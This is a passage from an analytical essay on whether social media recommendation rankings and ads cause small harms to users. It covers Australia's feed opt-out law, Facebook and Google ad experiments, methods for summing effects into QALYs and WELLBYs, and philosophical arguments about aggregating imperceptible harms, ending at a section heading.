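Australia is about to try something close to this. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that Parliament passed a law on November 25, 2026, that gives people a say in what they see when they open a social media app. The government says the law will take effect in 12 months. When the government published its draft, Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reported that companies that break the rules could be fined up to A$109 million.

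Under Australia's plan, platforms must send new and existing users a notification that lets them choose whether their default feed includes personalized recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Some coverage has overstated this as a switch to chronological feeds. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described it that way and on that basis called it a possible test case for other countries. Pearlman writes that most experts would have preferred feeds without recommendations unless the user asks for them.

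That difference will probably decide how much anyone can learn, because defaults can greatly change people's choices, as they did when Meta let users hide like counts. If few Australians give up recommendations, writers will have no reason to adapt. Even if many do, much of what Australians read comes from abroad, where the old rankings will still apply. The clearest signs of adaptation would come from local newspapers, politicians and businesses, whose readers are mostly Australian.

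The people who give up recommendations will also differ from those who keep them. If they are happier a year later, they may have been happier to begin with. The government could largely solve this problem by having platforms send the notification to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else six months later. Researchers could then compare the whole early group with the whole late group, whatever each person chose. The platforms could also randomly vary which option appears first, to show how much the notification's design affects people's choices.

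Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies say people use feeds less when they are unranked. The Australian law could confirm that within weeks, but a fall in time spent would not show whether users are glad of the change. Researchers would have to survey them to find out.

Existing users will still follow the accounts that years of recommendations led them to, so their feeds may improve only slowly, if at all. Researchers may learn the most from people who join after the law takes effect and decline recommendations from the first day. These users will choose whom to follow with much less influence from a ranking, which hardly anyone on a large platform has done for years.

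## Measuring the cost of too many or badly matched ads

The ranking experiments did not change the ads, although "too many ads" was the most frequent problem overall in Instagram's survey. An ad can harm a user in four ways. Suppose an ad for a desk lamp appears between two photographs a user came to see. It takes a few seconds of her attention. If she has no use for a lamp, she gets nothing in return. If she buys the lamp, she may pay more than another shop charges or end up with a bad seller. After enough disappointing ads, she may learn to skip all of them, including one that would have helped her.

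Researchers measure each cost differently:

| Cost | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention taken | Remove ads for a random group, then compare time spent or the payment people want for leaving | Costs too small to change either |
| Irrelevance | Keep the number of ads but swap in ones meant for other people | Relevant ads for bad products |
| Worse purchases | Compare the advertised product with what a search turns up | What people would have bought without the ad |
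| Learned avoidance | Show two groups different ads, then the same ads, and compare their clicks | The effort of ignoring ads |

### Hiding ads and swapping them

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two costs separately. Between June and December 2024, the researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. For six weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did, and then it began to change the ads for some of them. The researchers had planned to judge the results after another six weeks, but they left the changes running for about 19 weeks.

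At the start, ads made up about 13% of the items in the average participant's feed, a share known as the ad load. For 413 people, the extension hid nearly all the ads. For another 538, it kept the usual number of ads in the usual places but replaced them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other participants. Nobody could comment on a replaced ad, so for this test's control group the extension replaced each ad with itself, which meant the two groups differed only in how well the ads matched them.

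| Effect | Ads hidden | Ads meant for others |
|---|---|---|
| Ad load | −82% | no change |
| Clicks on ads | −0.11 SD | −0.25 SD |
| Active time, first six weeks | +6% (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
| Active time, all 19 weeks | +5% (not significant) | −13% |
| Payment wanted for leaving Facebook for four weeks | no significant change | no significant change |

The 6% gain amounts to about 39 seconds a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −4% to +16%. It became statistically significant when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values, so hiding ads probably makes people stay a little longer. The response is still very weak, with an elasticity of about 0.07 (6% divided by 82%), so cutting the number of ads by a tenth would raise time spent by about 0.7%.

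Badly matched ads seem to have mattered more, but only after a delay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people gradually learned that the ads were no longer relevant to them. If the 19-week estimates are right, people spent 5% less time with their usual ads than with almost none, and about 17% less with other people's ads. Targeting would then prevent most of the drop in time spent that badly matched ads cause. The extension couldn't replace video ads, so a full swap might have had a larger effect.

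However, the 13% fall was not statistically significant when the researchers accounted for the similarity between one person's days, although it was significant when they also reduced the influence of extreme values. Like the earlier extension trials, this one covered only desktop browsers.

### Nine years without ads

A much larger experiment avoids several of these problems. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users, on both phones and computers. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this holdout group to test whether people value Facebook more without ads.

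In the spring of 2022, researchers offered Facebook users in 13 countries money to leave the site for a month. Each person got one random offer between $5 and $100, which they could only accept or refuse. A small random sample of those who accepted later received the offer for real. From the 53,083 answers, the researchers estimated that half of the users without ads would refuse $31.95, and half of those with ads would refuse $31.04.

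The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). The 95% confidence interval runs from ads lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 a month to raising it by $1.25. (The paper labels the subtraction the other way around, but only this direction fits the two medians.) People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which is consistent with the weak response in the browser experiment. Nils Wernerfelt, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* that "people may actually just not care that much."

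This is the best available evidence on how much ads harm Facebook's users, but it has weaknesses. Fewer than one in 20 of the roughly 1.2 million people who saw the invitation answered the key question. People without ads were somewhat more likely to respond, and the researchers' weighting may not have fully corrected for this. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta at the time.

The holdout also measures only what happens when one person stops seeing ads while everyone else still sees them. If Facebook removed ads for everybody, it would need another source of money, and shops would have to find customers in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think some of these changes would make digital ads look more beneficial, since other research suggests that less effective advertising can lead to higher prices.

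### What indifference can mean

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat ads as a way for people to exchange attention for a service, and conclude that it is a relatively efficient one. In a simulation based on their results, a Facebook that charged a subscription instead would earn about the same profit, but users would benefit less because many would rather leave than pay. If people could choose between ads and a subscription, about 17% would subscribe. The researchers write that the dominance of advertising doesn't appear to reflect exploitation of consumers.

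That is a reasonable case against replacing ads with a fee, though it depends on some bold assumptions. One is that people would pay only 5% of what they would demand to leave, a ratio the researchers took from an earlier survey. The simulation also provides little evidence about low-grade misoptimization, because it compares advertising with a subscription, not with slightly fewer or better ads.

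A weak response also gives a company a reason to show more ads. If Facebook raised its ad load by 10% and people spent 0.7% less time there, they would still see about 9% more ads (1.10 × 0.993 ≈ 1.092). In the researchers' model, a profit-maximizing platform shows more ads to the people who react least. Facebook's behavior fits this model. About two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load came from lasting differences between people, and those whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had loads nearly two percentage points lower. Someone who dislikes ads but stays anyway may therefore get more of them than someone who would leave.

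The simplest explanation for the weak response is that the ads do users little harm. Scrolling past an ad for a lamp takes very little effort, and an occasional useful ad may make up for many useless ones.

Habit could produce the same results. A person who opens Facebook without deciding to won't open it much less because it has more ads, and she may never have tried going without them. Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, randomly changed whether people used ad blockers, which remove ads from web pages. After the experiment, people who had tried a blocker for the first time were more likely to keep the change than people who had given one up. If habit were the whole explanation, the two changes should have lasted about equally well. This suggests that some people put up with ads partly because they don't know what browsing without them is like.

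The browser experiment on Facebook recruited participants through Facebook ads, so it left out people with working ad blockers. About 40% of internet users now block ads, according to later slides by Lin and colleagues. The experiment's estimates may therefore understate how strongly users in general react to ads.

The measure may also be too imprecise to detect a small harm. Suppose someone sees 20 ads a day and spends three seconds on each. That takes a minute a day, or half an hour a month. If she values her time at $5 an hour, the ads cost her $2.50 a month, and the nine-year holdout can't rule out a loss of that size. Its confidence interval is narrow compared with the $31 that people wanted for leaving Facebook, but not compared with what the ads earn. At the time, Facebook took in an average of $3.18 a month per user worldwide, but $16.10 in the United States and Canada. The browser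 experiment measured willingness to accept even less precisely, so its null result adds little evidence.

When people decide what payment to accept, they can also count only the losses they notice. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who worked on the ad-blocker experiment, testified to the US Federal Trade Commission that harms from the loss of privacy are diffuse, slow to appear and rarely felt consciously, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection and the Future of Online Advertising*. Similarly, if the woman never learns that another shop sold her lamp for less, overpaying won't affect how much she would want to be paid to give up Facebook.

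### What well-targeted ads lead people to buy

Swapping the ads showed that targeting gets people to click. But a click can lead to a bad deal, and the ad auction can favor bad deals even when the targeting is perfect.

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $30. One charges $50 and the other $40. An ad for the expensive lamp leads to a sale once in 100 showings, and an ad for the cheap one leads to 1.5 sales. Before paying for the ad, the shops earn on average:

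Expensive shop: 0.01 × $20 = 20 cents per showing

Cheap shop: 0.015 × $10 = 15 cents per showing

The expensive shop can afford to bid more, so the woman sees its ad. She may well want a lamp, and the ad would count as well targeted, but she would have been better off seeing the other ad.

In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (2022), Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti tested how good such offers are in practice. They asked 487 Americans to visit ordinary websites in their own browsers and copy the links from ads for physical products. Research assistants then searched Google for a competitor to each of the 1,169 usable products. About a week later, participants rated the advertised products, the competitors and some products from other people's ads.

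Sellers in the ads were more likely to have an F grade from the Better Business Bureau, which grades how American businesses deal with complaints. Their average customer rating was also slightly lower, at 3.41 stars against 3.53. Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones and about as relevant as those from the search, but not very relevant in absolute terms.

The results on price were more mixed. Competing products cost about 10% less than those in the ads, but they may have differed in quality. A fairer comparison covers 609 advertised products for which other sellers offered the identical item. The price in the ad was 7.75% below the average price on the first page of search results, but 7.9% above the lowest price there. The ad therefore gave shoppers a better price than they would have got by clicking on a search result at random, but a worse one than they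 could have found by comparing a few prices.

A second study, with 493 people, had less favorable results for ads. Prices in ads averaged 25% above prices in search results, according to Jiang's *Discussion: Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. The estimated benefit to buyers was higher from ads than from random products, but lower than from search. The ads seemed more relevant mainly because participants had already searched for the advertised products. If the woman looked up a lamp yesterday, an ad for it may be highly relevant to her, but it doesn't save her much searching.

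These studies compare offers, not purchases, and exclude sites that require a login, such as Facebook, so they can't show that Facebook's ads lead to bad deals. They also found that ads had the benefit of introducing people to smaller, less familiar shops, some of which are presumably good. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Schnadower Mustri and colleagues describe, blocking ads made almost no difference to how people fared as buyers, although those ads weren't based on anyone's past browsing.

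The ad-blocker experiment comes closer to testing what happens to buyers in daily life. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) report in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* that people who began to block ads had fewer regrets about their purchases, and people who stopped blocking them were less satisfied with what they had recently bought. The paper also cites a study in which complaints of fraud fell substantially after Apple let iPhone users refuse tracking across apps. These findings are consistent, but Acquisti helped produce much of the evidence, including the product comparisons and the ad-blocker experiment, so other teams should repeat the work.

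Targeted ads could also affect people who never click on them. In a theoretical model by Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, the most profitable way for a platform to sell targeted ads leads shops to charge inefficiently high prices off the platform. Everyone who buys from those shops there pays more, even people who use ad blockers, so an experiment that removes one person's ads can't detect the cost. Nobody has measured whether this effect outweighs the savings when ads help new shops compete.

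### Learning to ignore ads

Bad ads can also lose money for the business that shows them. For *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (2013), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri paid people a small amount for each email they sorted and let them quit whenever they liked. People who saw annoying ads beside the emails quit sooner than those who saw inoffensive ads or none. To get as much work from them as from people without ads, the researchers would have had to pay about $1.50 more per thousand emails. A website that earns less than that per thousand showings of an annoying ad may therefore lose money on it.

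The reaction was probably stronger than on Facebook because people had little reason to stay in an email-sorting task, which has no photographs from friends or family. A service that people find hard to leave can show them more annoying ads before its traffic suffers noticeably.

But people can keep using a service and stop looking at its ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this "ads blindness" among people who used Google's search engine. They showed two random groups different ads for a while and then gave both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks during the second period had to come from what people had learned in the first. People who had seen poor ads, or reached poor pages after clicking an ad, became less likely to click on later ads, while good ads made people more likely to click.

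A short test can favor too many ads because it can end before people learn whether the ads are worth reading. Suppose a results page has four ads, which get 30, 10, 4 and 2 clicks per thousand searches. Removing the two weakest loses 6 of the 46 clicks, or 13%, so the change fails a two-week test. But if people gradually learn that the remaining ads are worth reading and click on them 15% more often, the total rises from 40 back to 46. The company then earns about as much as before with half as many ads.

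Google acted on its results by giving ad quality more weight in its auction and cutting the ad load on mobile searches by 50%. Hohnhold and colleagues reported large improvements in user experience measures, and estimated that the gain in clicks would eventually more than make up for the lost revenue.

Google's researchers still judged success partly by clicks, which don't show whether people bought good products. Search ads also differ from ads in a feed, because someone who types "desk lamp" has already said what she wants. Even so, if the company's estimate was right, people who searched on their phones had been seeing twice as many ads as Google needed to show them. Each extra ad did them almost no harm, but the harm recurred with every search, and it persisted because the extra ads raised short-run revenue. This is one of the clearest cases of low-grade misoptimization, and Google found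 it only by measuring how much people had learned to ignore ads.

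## Turning small effects into a total

An unneeded ad on a mobile search costs one person almost nothing, but people make billions of searches. To judge whether such a loss matters, somebody has to add it up. The calculation multiplies four quantities and subtracts a fifth:

Total = *N* × *d* × *c* × *T* − *B*

- *N*, the number of people affected
- *d*, the average loss per person, usually in SD
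- *c*, the rate for converting SD into a common unit
- *T*, the number of years the loss lasts
- *B*, whatever people would lose by switching to the alternative, in the same unit

Researchers mostly use three units: money, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the WELLBY. A QALY is one year of life in full health. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year, so raising ten people from 7.0 to 7.1 for a year produces one WELLBY.

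The size of *B* depends on what the current service is compared with. If the alternative is no service, *B* includes the photographs of the woman's sister and everything else she would miss. If the alternative is a better ranking of the same posts, she keeps all of that, and *B* includes only what the new ranking does worse.

Every step needs a range as well as a best guess. Errors multiply along with the quantities, so if three steps could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27.

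### Losses that last, deepen or fade

The hardest quantity to pin down is usually *T*, because experiments last weeks and people use feeds for years. Suppose a feed lowers someone's mood by 0.06 SD at first. The loss could stay constant, in which case she is no worse off in the tenth year than in the first, but the total keeps growing. It could deepen, perhaps because she gradually loses touch with friends. Or it could fade as she gets used to the feed. The table compares the three, with totals in SD-years (one SD for one year):

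| Course of the loss | Loss after six weeks | Total after 1 year | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.060 SD | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Deepens by 0.06 SD a year | 0.067 SD | 0.09 | 3.60 |
| Halves every six months | 0.051 SD | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After ten years the largest total is more than 80 times the smallest, but after six weeks the three losses are nearly the same. The 2020 experiment in which people left Facebook couldn't have distinguished the three. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, which includes all three six-week figures, and it measured mood only once after people had left.

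In the trial that hid toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people with the filter had 0.17 SD more symptoms than the control group after six weeks and 0.13 SD more after twelve. This is evidence that the harm doesn't disappear within weeks. But it doesn't show whether the harm stays constant or slowly fades, because fewer people answered the later survey and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

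Rapid deepening is the easiest of the three to doubt. A loss that grew by 0.06 SD a year would reach 0.66 SD after ten years. Allcott and colleagues report that a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, from all causes combined. Something else could have offset a larger loss, but nobody has shown that it did.

Fading is harder to judge because a person can adapt in one respect and not in another. The woman may stop minding that she scrolls until ten, and her mood may recover completely, but she may still not call her sister. Her loss would then seem to fade in a mood survey but stay constant in a record of her evenings. To track either measure over time, a company would have to ask a long-run holdout and its comparison group the same questions every few months for several years.

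### A million years of healthy life

The best-known total comes from a 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon. They started from companies' own figures for how long people spent on their services each day: about 1 billion hours on Facebook, more than 1 billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. They used a total of 2.4 billion, which they called a reasonably conservative order-of-magnitude estimate, while noting that recommender systems don't account for all of this time. The rest takes two lines:

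2.4 billion hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million person-years a year

100 million person-years × 1% = 1 million QALYs a year

Dividing 2.4 billion hours a day by 24 gives the average number of people using these services at any moment, which is 100 million. The 1% is the assumed difference in well-being between time on current systems and time on systems that served their users better. For someone who spends an hour a day on a feed, that difference is like losing 36 seconds of the hour.

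The estimate of hours is fairly reliable. Using only the three published figures would lower the result by about 11%. The 1% figure is not based on data; the essay's only justification is that it "seems conservative." Treating a 1% loss of well-being as a 1% loss of health is a further assumption.

Vendrov and Nixon wrote that the true figure could easily be two orders of magnitude higher or lower, or from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. The top of that range would equal all 100 million person-years of use, as if every hour on a feed were no better than being dead. So a total that high would require large effects beyond the hours of use, such as on people's sleep or friendships. Vendrov and Nixon consider such effects likely but don't estimate them.

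The range also excludes zero and negative values. In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that it had not established that there was a problem at all. He went through the four links it gave as evidence of harm: two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's software, and a paper on phones and thinking ability. He asked why anyone should blame recommender systems for the effect in that last paper when email could just as well be the cause. He wasn't convinced there was *no* problem either, but he argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could be confident that a given change would help and not hurt.

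A co-author of the essay agreed that the evidence of harm was weak, but replied that some changes would probably do a great deal of good even if current systems caused no particular problem. The main example was optimizing for what users judge worthwhile on reflection. Shah answered that this could go wrong. A company might collect judgments from unrepresentative users and make the service nearly useless for everyone else, or people might condemn "unvirtuous fun" when asked, and the system would remove it.

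In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative." They said their main argument didn't depend strongly on that evidence, because they mostly wanted to show that work on recommender systems would help with the safety of more powerful AI. The estimate of a million QALYs, however, depends entirely on the harm being real. It is useful for showing what a 1% loss would add up to, but it isn't evidence that people are losing 1%.

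### The same sum from an experiment

An evaluator can replace the assumed 1% with a measured effect. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations. The average effect across both services and all three questions was equivalent to 3.8% of people changing their answer about feeling happy from "sometimes" to "often."

The table converts the Facebook result into WELLBYs for 100 million users, a number chosen for convenience. Only the first row comes from the experiment. The other inputs are assumptions, and the range for how the effect changes over time comes from the fading and deepening losses above.

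| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in mood from leaving (SD) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Share that carries over to life satisfaction | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Points of life satisfaction in one SD | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Course of the effect over one year | 0.54 | 1 | 1.5 |
| WELLBYs per person per year | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| WELLBYs for 100 million users | 1.2 million | 12 million | 34 million |

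The calculation also assumes that all users would react like the volunteers, and that each person leaves while everyone else stays.

The high total is 28 times the low one. That exaggerates the uncertainty, since all four inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest at once. An evaluator could get a more realistic range by drawing each input at random from its range a few thousand times and reporting where most of the totals fall. But this would not correct an assumption that is wrong in every draw.

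Even a precise total would value access to the whole service, not measure the harm from low-grade misoptimization. Measuring that harm requires knowing the effect of a better ranking, which nobody has measured reliably. In the experiment on X, switching the ranking off was unlikely to have improved well-being by more than 0.03 SD. With the same central conversions, the likely upper limit on the gain from a chronological feed is about 6 million WELLBYs a year for 100 million users, and the true figure could be zero or negative. An alternative better than a chronological feed might produce a larger gain.

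The benefits are hard to subtract. *Is this a lot or a little?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds to the deactivation result by suggesting a simple model in which Facebook and Instagram help people do practical things, such as staying in touch with friends, while causing "a very modest annoyance." The mood questions would miss some of those benefits, since someone may be glad she heard about a cousin's wedding without having felt any happier that month.

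The prices people put on using Facebook suggest that its benefits are substantial. If a WELLBY is worth $10,000, the central estimate implies that leaving Facebook would be worth $100 a month to the average user. But when Facebook's researchers offered people money to leave for a month, half would have refused $31. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether Facebook is good for its users.

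An evaluator should report both the price people named and the effect on their mood, and explain why the two figures differ, rather than subtract one from the other. People may already have taken some of the effect on their mood into account when they named a price, so subtracting would count that part twice. The price may also reflect habit or the fear of being left out.

### When the remedy does the harm

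Researchers in the toxicity trial converted symptom scores into a dollar figure. They first used a published formula to turn each participant's depression score, anxiety score and age into a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The filter lowered the average health score by 0.0195. The trial lasted six weeks, so multiplying by 6/52 gives a loss of about 0.00225 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per person, or 20 hours of healthy life.

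Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues converted this into money by valuing a year of each person's health at that person's household income. They estimated a loss of $158 per person (95% confidence interval $38 to $243). Using income makes a rich person's depression count for more than a poor person's. At the fixed prices health economists commonly use, $50,000 to $150,000 per QALY, the loss is $113 to $338.

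The calculation assumes that people suffered the full loss from the first day, although the trial measured symptoms only at the end of the six weeks. If the harm built up evenly, the total would be about half as large. The researchers did not extend the figure beyond six weeks. If the loss stayed constant for a year, 100 million users would lose nearly 2 million QALYs because of a filter meant to improve their feeds. That is twice what Vendrov and Nixon estimated for all recommender systems.

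The example supports Shah's warning about the direction of an effect. A company can still make the right decision using a total that is wrong by a factor of ten, but a total with the wrong sign would lead it to spend money on making people worse off. The example isn't a forecast, because the trial was small and didn't measure any benefit to the people whom toxic posts insult.

The trial also provides a check on the WELLBY calculation. If a worsening of 0.15 SD means a loss of 0.0195 QALYs over a year, then 0.06 SD means a loss of about 0.008, or 780,000 QALYs across 100 million Facebook users. The calculation above gave 12 million WELLBYs, so each QALY would correspond to about 15 WELLBYs. But a person who went from the bottom of the life satisfaction scale to the top for a whole year would gain only 10 WELLBYs. Either the health score leaves out much of what makes people mildly unhappy,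 or a small change in mood affects life satisfaction less than the central estimate assumes. Both are plausible, and an evaluator who reported only one unit would not notice the discrepancy.

### Do small effects accumulate?

Psychologists disagree about whether a small effect in a short study is a reason to expect a large one later. Much of the argument goes back to 1985, when Robert Abelson calculated that differences in skill between major league baseball players explain only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat. Luck decides almost all of that result, but over a season it mostly cancels out, and the better batter clearly gets more hits.

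Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, apply this reasoning to psychology, arguing that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining single events but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run." A trait may affect each conversation only slightly, they point out, but it doesn't take long to have 550 conversations. Götz and colleagues went further and called small effects the "indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology, partly because they become meaningful over time and across many people. The Facebook result, 0.06 SD, equals a correlation of about 0.03, so anyone who calls it important will probably need an argument of this kind.

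Primbs and colleagues responded to Götz and colleagues in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, warning that researchers could use the argument to justify the importance of any small effect. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, looked at 48 works that cited Götz and colleagues. Of these, 31 did so to defend the importance of an effect, and none considered why the effect might not matter.

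Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to name the mechanisms that could enlarge or shrink an effect outside the study, and to explain why one set should outweigh the other. For the woman's feed, this gives several testable claims. Repetition would enlarge the loss, as would later consequences, such as a late night spoiling the next day's work. The loss could shrink if she became habituated, set a time limit, or returned to her usual level of happiness, as people often do after a change in circumstances.

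Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that the baseball example is misleading even without any habituation. Let *m* be the variation in an outcome that comes from the cause under study, *s* the variation from other causes that stay the same each time, and *u* the variation from luck. If the cause itself stays stable, the share of the variation that it explains after *n* occasions is:

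*m* / (*m* + *s* + *u*/*n*)

In Abelson's example *s* is zero, because skill simply means a player's long-run average. As luck cancels out, the share of variation explained by skill rises from 0.3% to about three-quarters after 1,000 turns at bat. But if 5% of the remaining variation came from other stable causes, skill would explain only about 6% after the same number of turns. Most psychological outcomes have many stable causes. A person's happiness over ten years depends on her health, marriage and income as well as her feed, and none of these cancel out. The share explained by an effect can even shrink over time if part of the effect was temporary. Berggren and Flake conclude that anyone who claims an effect accumulates has to demonstrate it.

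That rule is sound, but the formula measures the share of the *differences between people* that a cause explains, not the total harm. A feed could explain almost none of the differences in happiness between people and still make each user lose 0.12 WELLBYs a year. After ten years, each would have lost 1.2 WELLBYs if the loss stayed constant. Adaptation would reduce that total, but other causes of happiness would not. The total therefore depends on whether the daily loss persists, which only long studies can establish.

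### Many people, slightly worse off

A small loss can also matter because of how many people it affects. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a 2025 paper on interpreting effects in a large study of American adolescents, gives three reasons why a small effect might be important: it reaches a large population, it concerns a grave outcome such as death, or it builds up over time. Aspirin is a standard example. In one trial, its correlation with avoiding a heart attack was only 0.034, about the same as the correlation between leaving Facebook and a better mood. Yet according to Berggren and Flake, aspirin nearly halved the risk in that trial, from 1.71% to 0.93%. The researchers counted heart attacks directly, so they didn't have to speculate about how small effects might accumulate. The same correlation can therefore represent lives saved or a slightly better mood for a month.

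A slight shift in a common trait can also increase the number of serious cases. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in the 1980s that many people at slightly raised risk can produce more illness than a few people at high risk. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and 10% of people are above the level that would worry a doctor. If everyone's distress rises by 0.06 SD, that share becomes 11.1%. In a population of 100 million, that is 1.1 million more people, though hardly any of them would have noticed the change.

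This depends on the loss being spread evenly, which average effects can't show. In the toxicity trial, an even shift of 0.15 SD would have raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 5 or 6 percentage points. The actual increase was 12 percentage points, which an even shift doesn't explain well. People close to the cutoff may have reacted more strongly than others, or the figure may be partly due to chance.

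### Comparing the size with other things

Allcott and colleagues compare the effects of leaving Facebook and Instagram with several known effects. Across 419 randomized trials, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook improved it by about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15% as much. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) The gap in mood between Republicans and Democrats in the study was 0.48 SD, eight times the Facebook effect. But the control groups' mood fell by only 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, so leaving either service offset roughly half or more of that drop.

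For people aged 18 to 24, the benefit of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as the 0.37 SD decline in young people's mental health since 2008. The 17% is not an estimate of how much of the decline Instagram caused, because the experiment measured five extra weeks away for one person at a time, whereas the decline took place over 14 years in which nearly everyone's friends joined such services too. A study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which Allcott and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring what happens when a whole community joins. It found that mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, but Facebook had no news feed then.

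Whether a fifth of the effect of therapy is a lot depends on what people have to do or give up to get it. Therapy takes hours of each patient's time, and leaving Facebook means losing its benefits. A change to the ranking could reach 100 million people with no effort on their part, so even a tenth of the effect of therapy, or 0.027 SD, could be worth having. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, a company would need about 21,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small and tell whether it was a gain or a loss.

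## Whether many trivial losses amount to a serious wrong

A company that finds its ranking costs each user a little could reply that nobody has lost enough to complain about. Anyone who calls the result a serious wrong needs four premises:

1. Each loss is a real loss to the person who bears it.
2. It makes moral sense to add the losses together.
3. The total is large.
4. Somebody is responsible for it.

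The third premise is empirical, and for most feeds the evidence doesn't yet show how large the total is, or even that it is a loss. The other premises depend on moral argument, so someone could accept the largest estimate of the total loss and still reject one of them.

### Losses that nobody notices

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests the first premise with a story about a thousand torturers. In the "Bad Old Days," each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by evening the victim is in severe pain. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, no turn of the switch would be wrong, and the torturers would have done nothing wrong all day.

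In Parfit's next case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

One reply is that a pain can't get worse unless the person could notice the difference. Parfit answers with a case in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve a thousand thirsty men equally. Once a hundred have poured, each man will get a tenth of a pint. Another pint would add a thousandth of a pint to his share, which is too little for him to notice. If relief that nobody could notice doesn't count, 101 pints are no better than 100, 102 are no better than 101, and so on up to 1,000, so a full pint would relieve a man's thirst no more than a tenth of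 a pint does. To avoid this absurd result, Parfit accepts that someone can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell.

Warren Quinn disagreed, using an example that Norcross (1997) describes in *Comparing Harms*. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, from off to agonizing, and gets $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He can't feel any single step, so he always accepts. At the top he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. Quinn held that no step makes the man less comfortable. Norcross replies that if the man compared each setting with zero, there would have to be a first setting that felt worse, or at least a first that no longer definitely felt the same. *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms* uses the term "ex nihilo" for the opposing claim that a series of changes can do harm even though none of them makes anything worse.

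Norcross's reply is convincing, but we can recognize much of the harm from feeds without relying on it. A clock can measure ten lost minutes, and Parfit's example of a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus, delaying a thousand people by two seconds each, involves no unfelt pain. People can also notice a harm without noticing its cause, as in Parfit's example of a dose of radiation that leads to cancer many years later. Similarly, the woman with the feed may realize that she and her sister have drifted apart without connecting this to her evenings online.

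The dispute does matter for a slight fall in mood that the person could never detect. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, asks the same question about people who suffered allegedly imperceptible effects of the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. If Parfit is right, such a loss can be real even though nobody will ever complain about it.

### Adding up one person's evenings

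Ten minutes a day for forty years comes to about 2,400 hours, or 60 weeks of full-time work. Adding up these minutes is much less controversial than adding up losses across people, because one person bears the whole loss. She can weigh it against everything she got from the feed and decide that it wasn't worth it, as Quinn's man does when he reaches the top setting.

The 2,400 hours had some value to her. If each minute was half as good as what she would otherwise have done, she lost the equivalent of 1,200 hours. The time also came in ten minutes a night, so she couldn't have used it as she could have used a year off. She couldn't have trained as a carpenter, but she could have made 14,600 short phone calls to her sister.

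Some philosophers deny that enough small harms always outweigh a large one, even within one life. Larry Temkin holds that two years of torture would be worse than a mildly annoying hangnail that lasted for any length of time. Norcross replies that a life of tasteless food, uncomfortable clothes, a lumpy bed, a tedious job and bad relationships might not be worth living, although nothing in it resembles torture, while a very long and otherwise happy life could be worth living despite two years of torture. He admits that this doesn't prove his point about the hangnail. But we can recognize 2,400 hours as a substantial loss without comparing a feed with torture.

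### A tiny loss to each of a billion people

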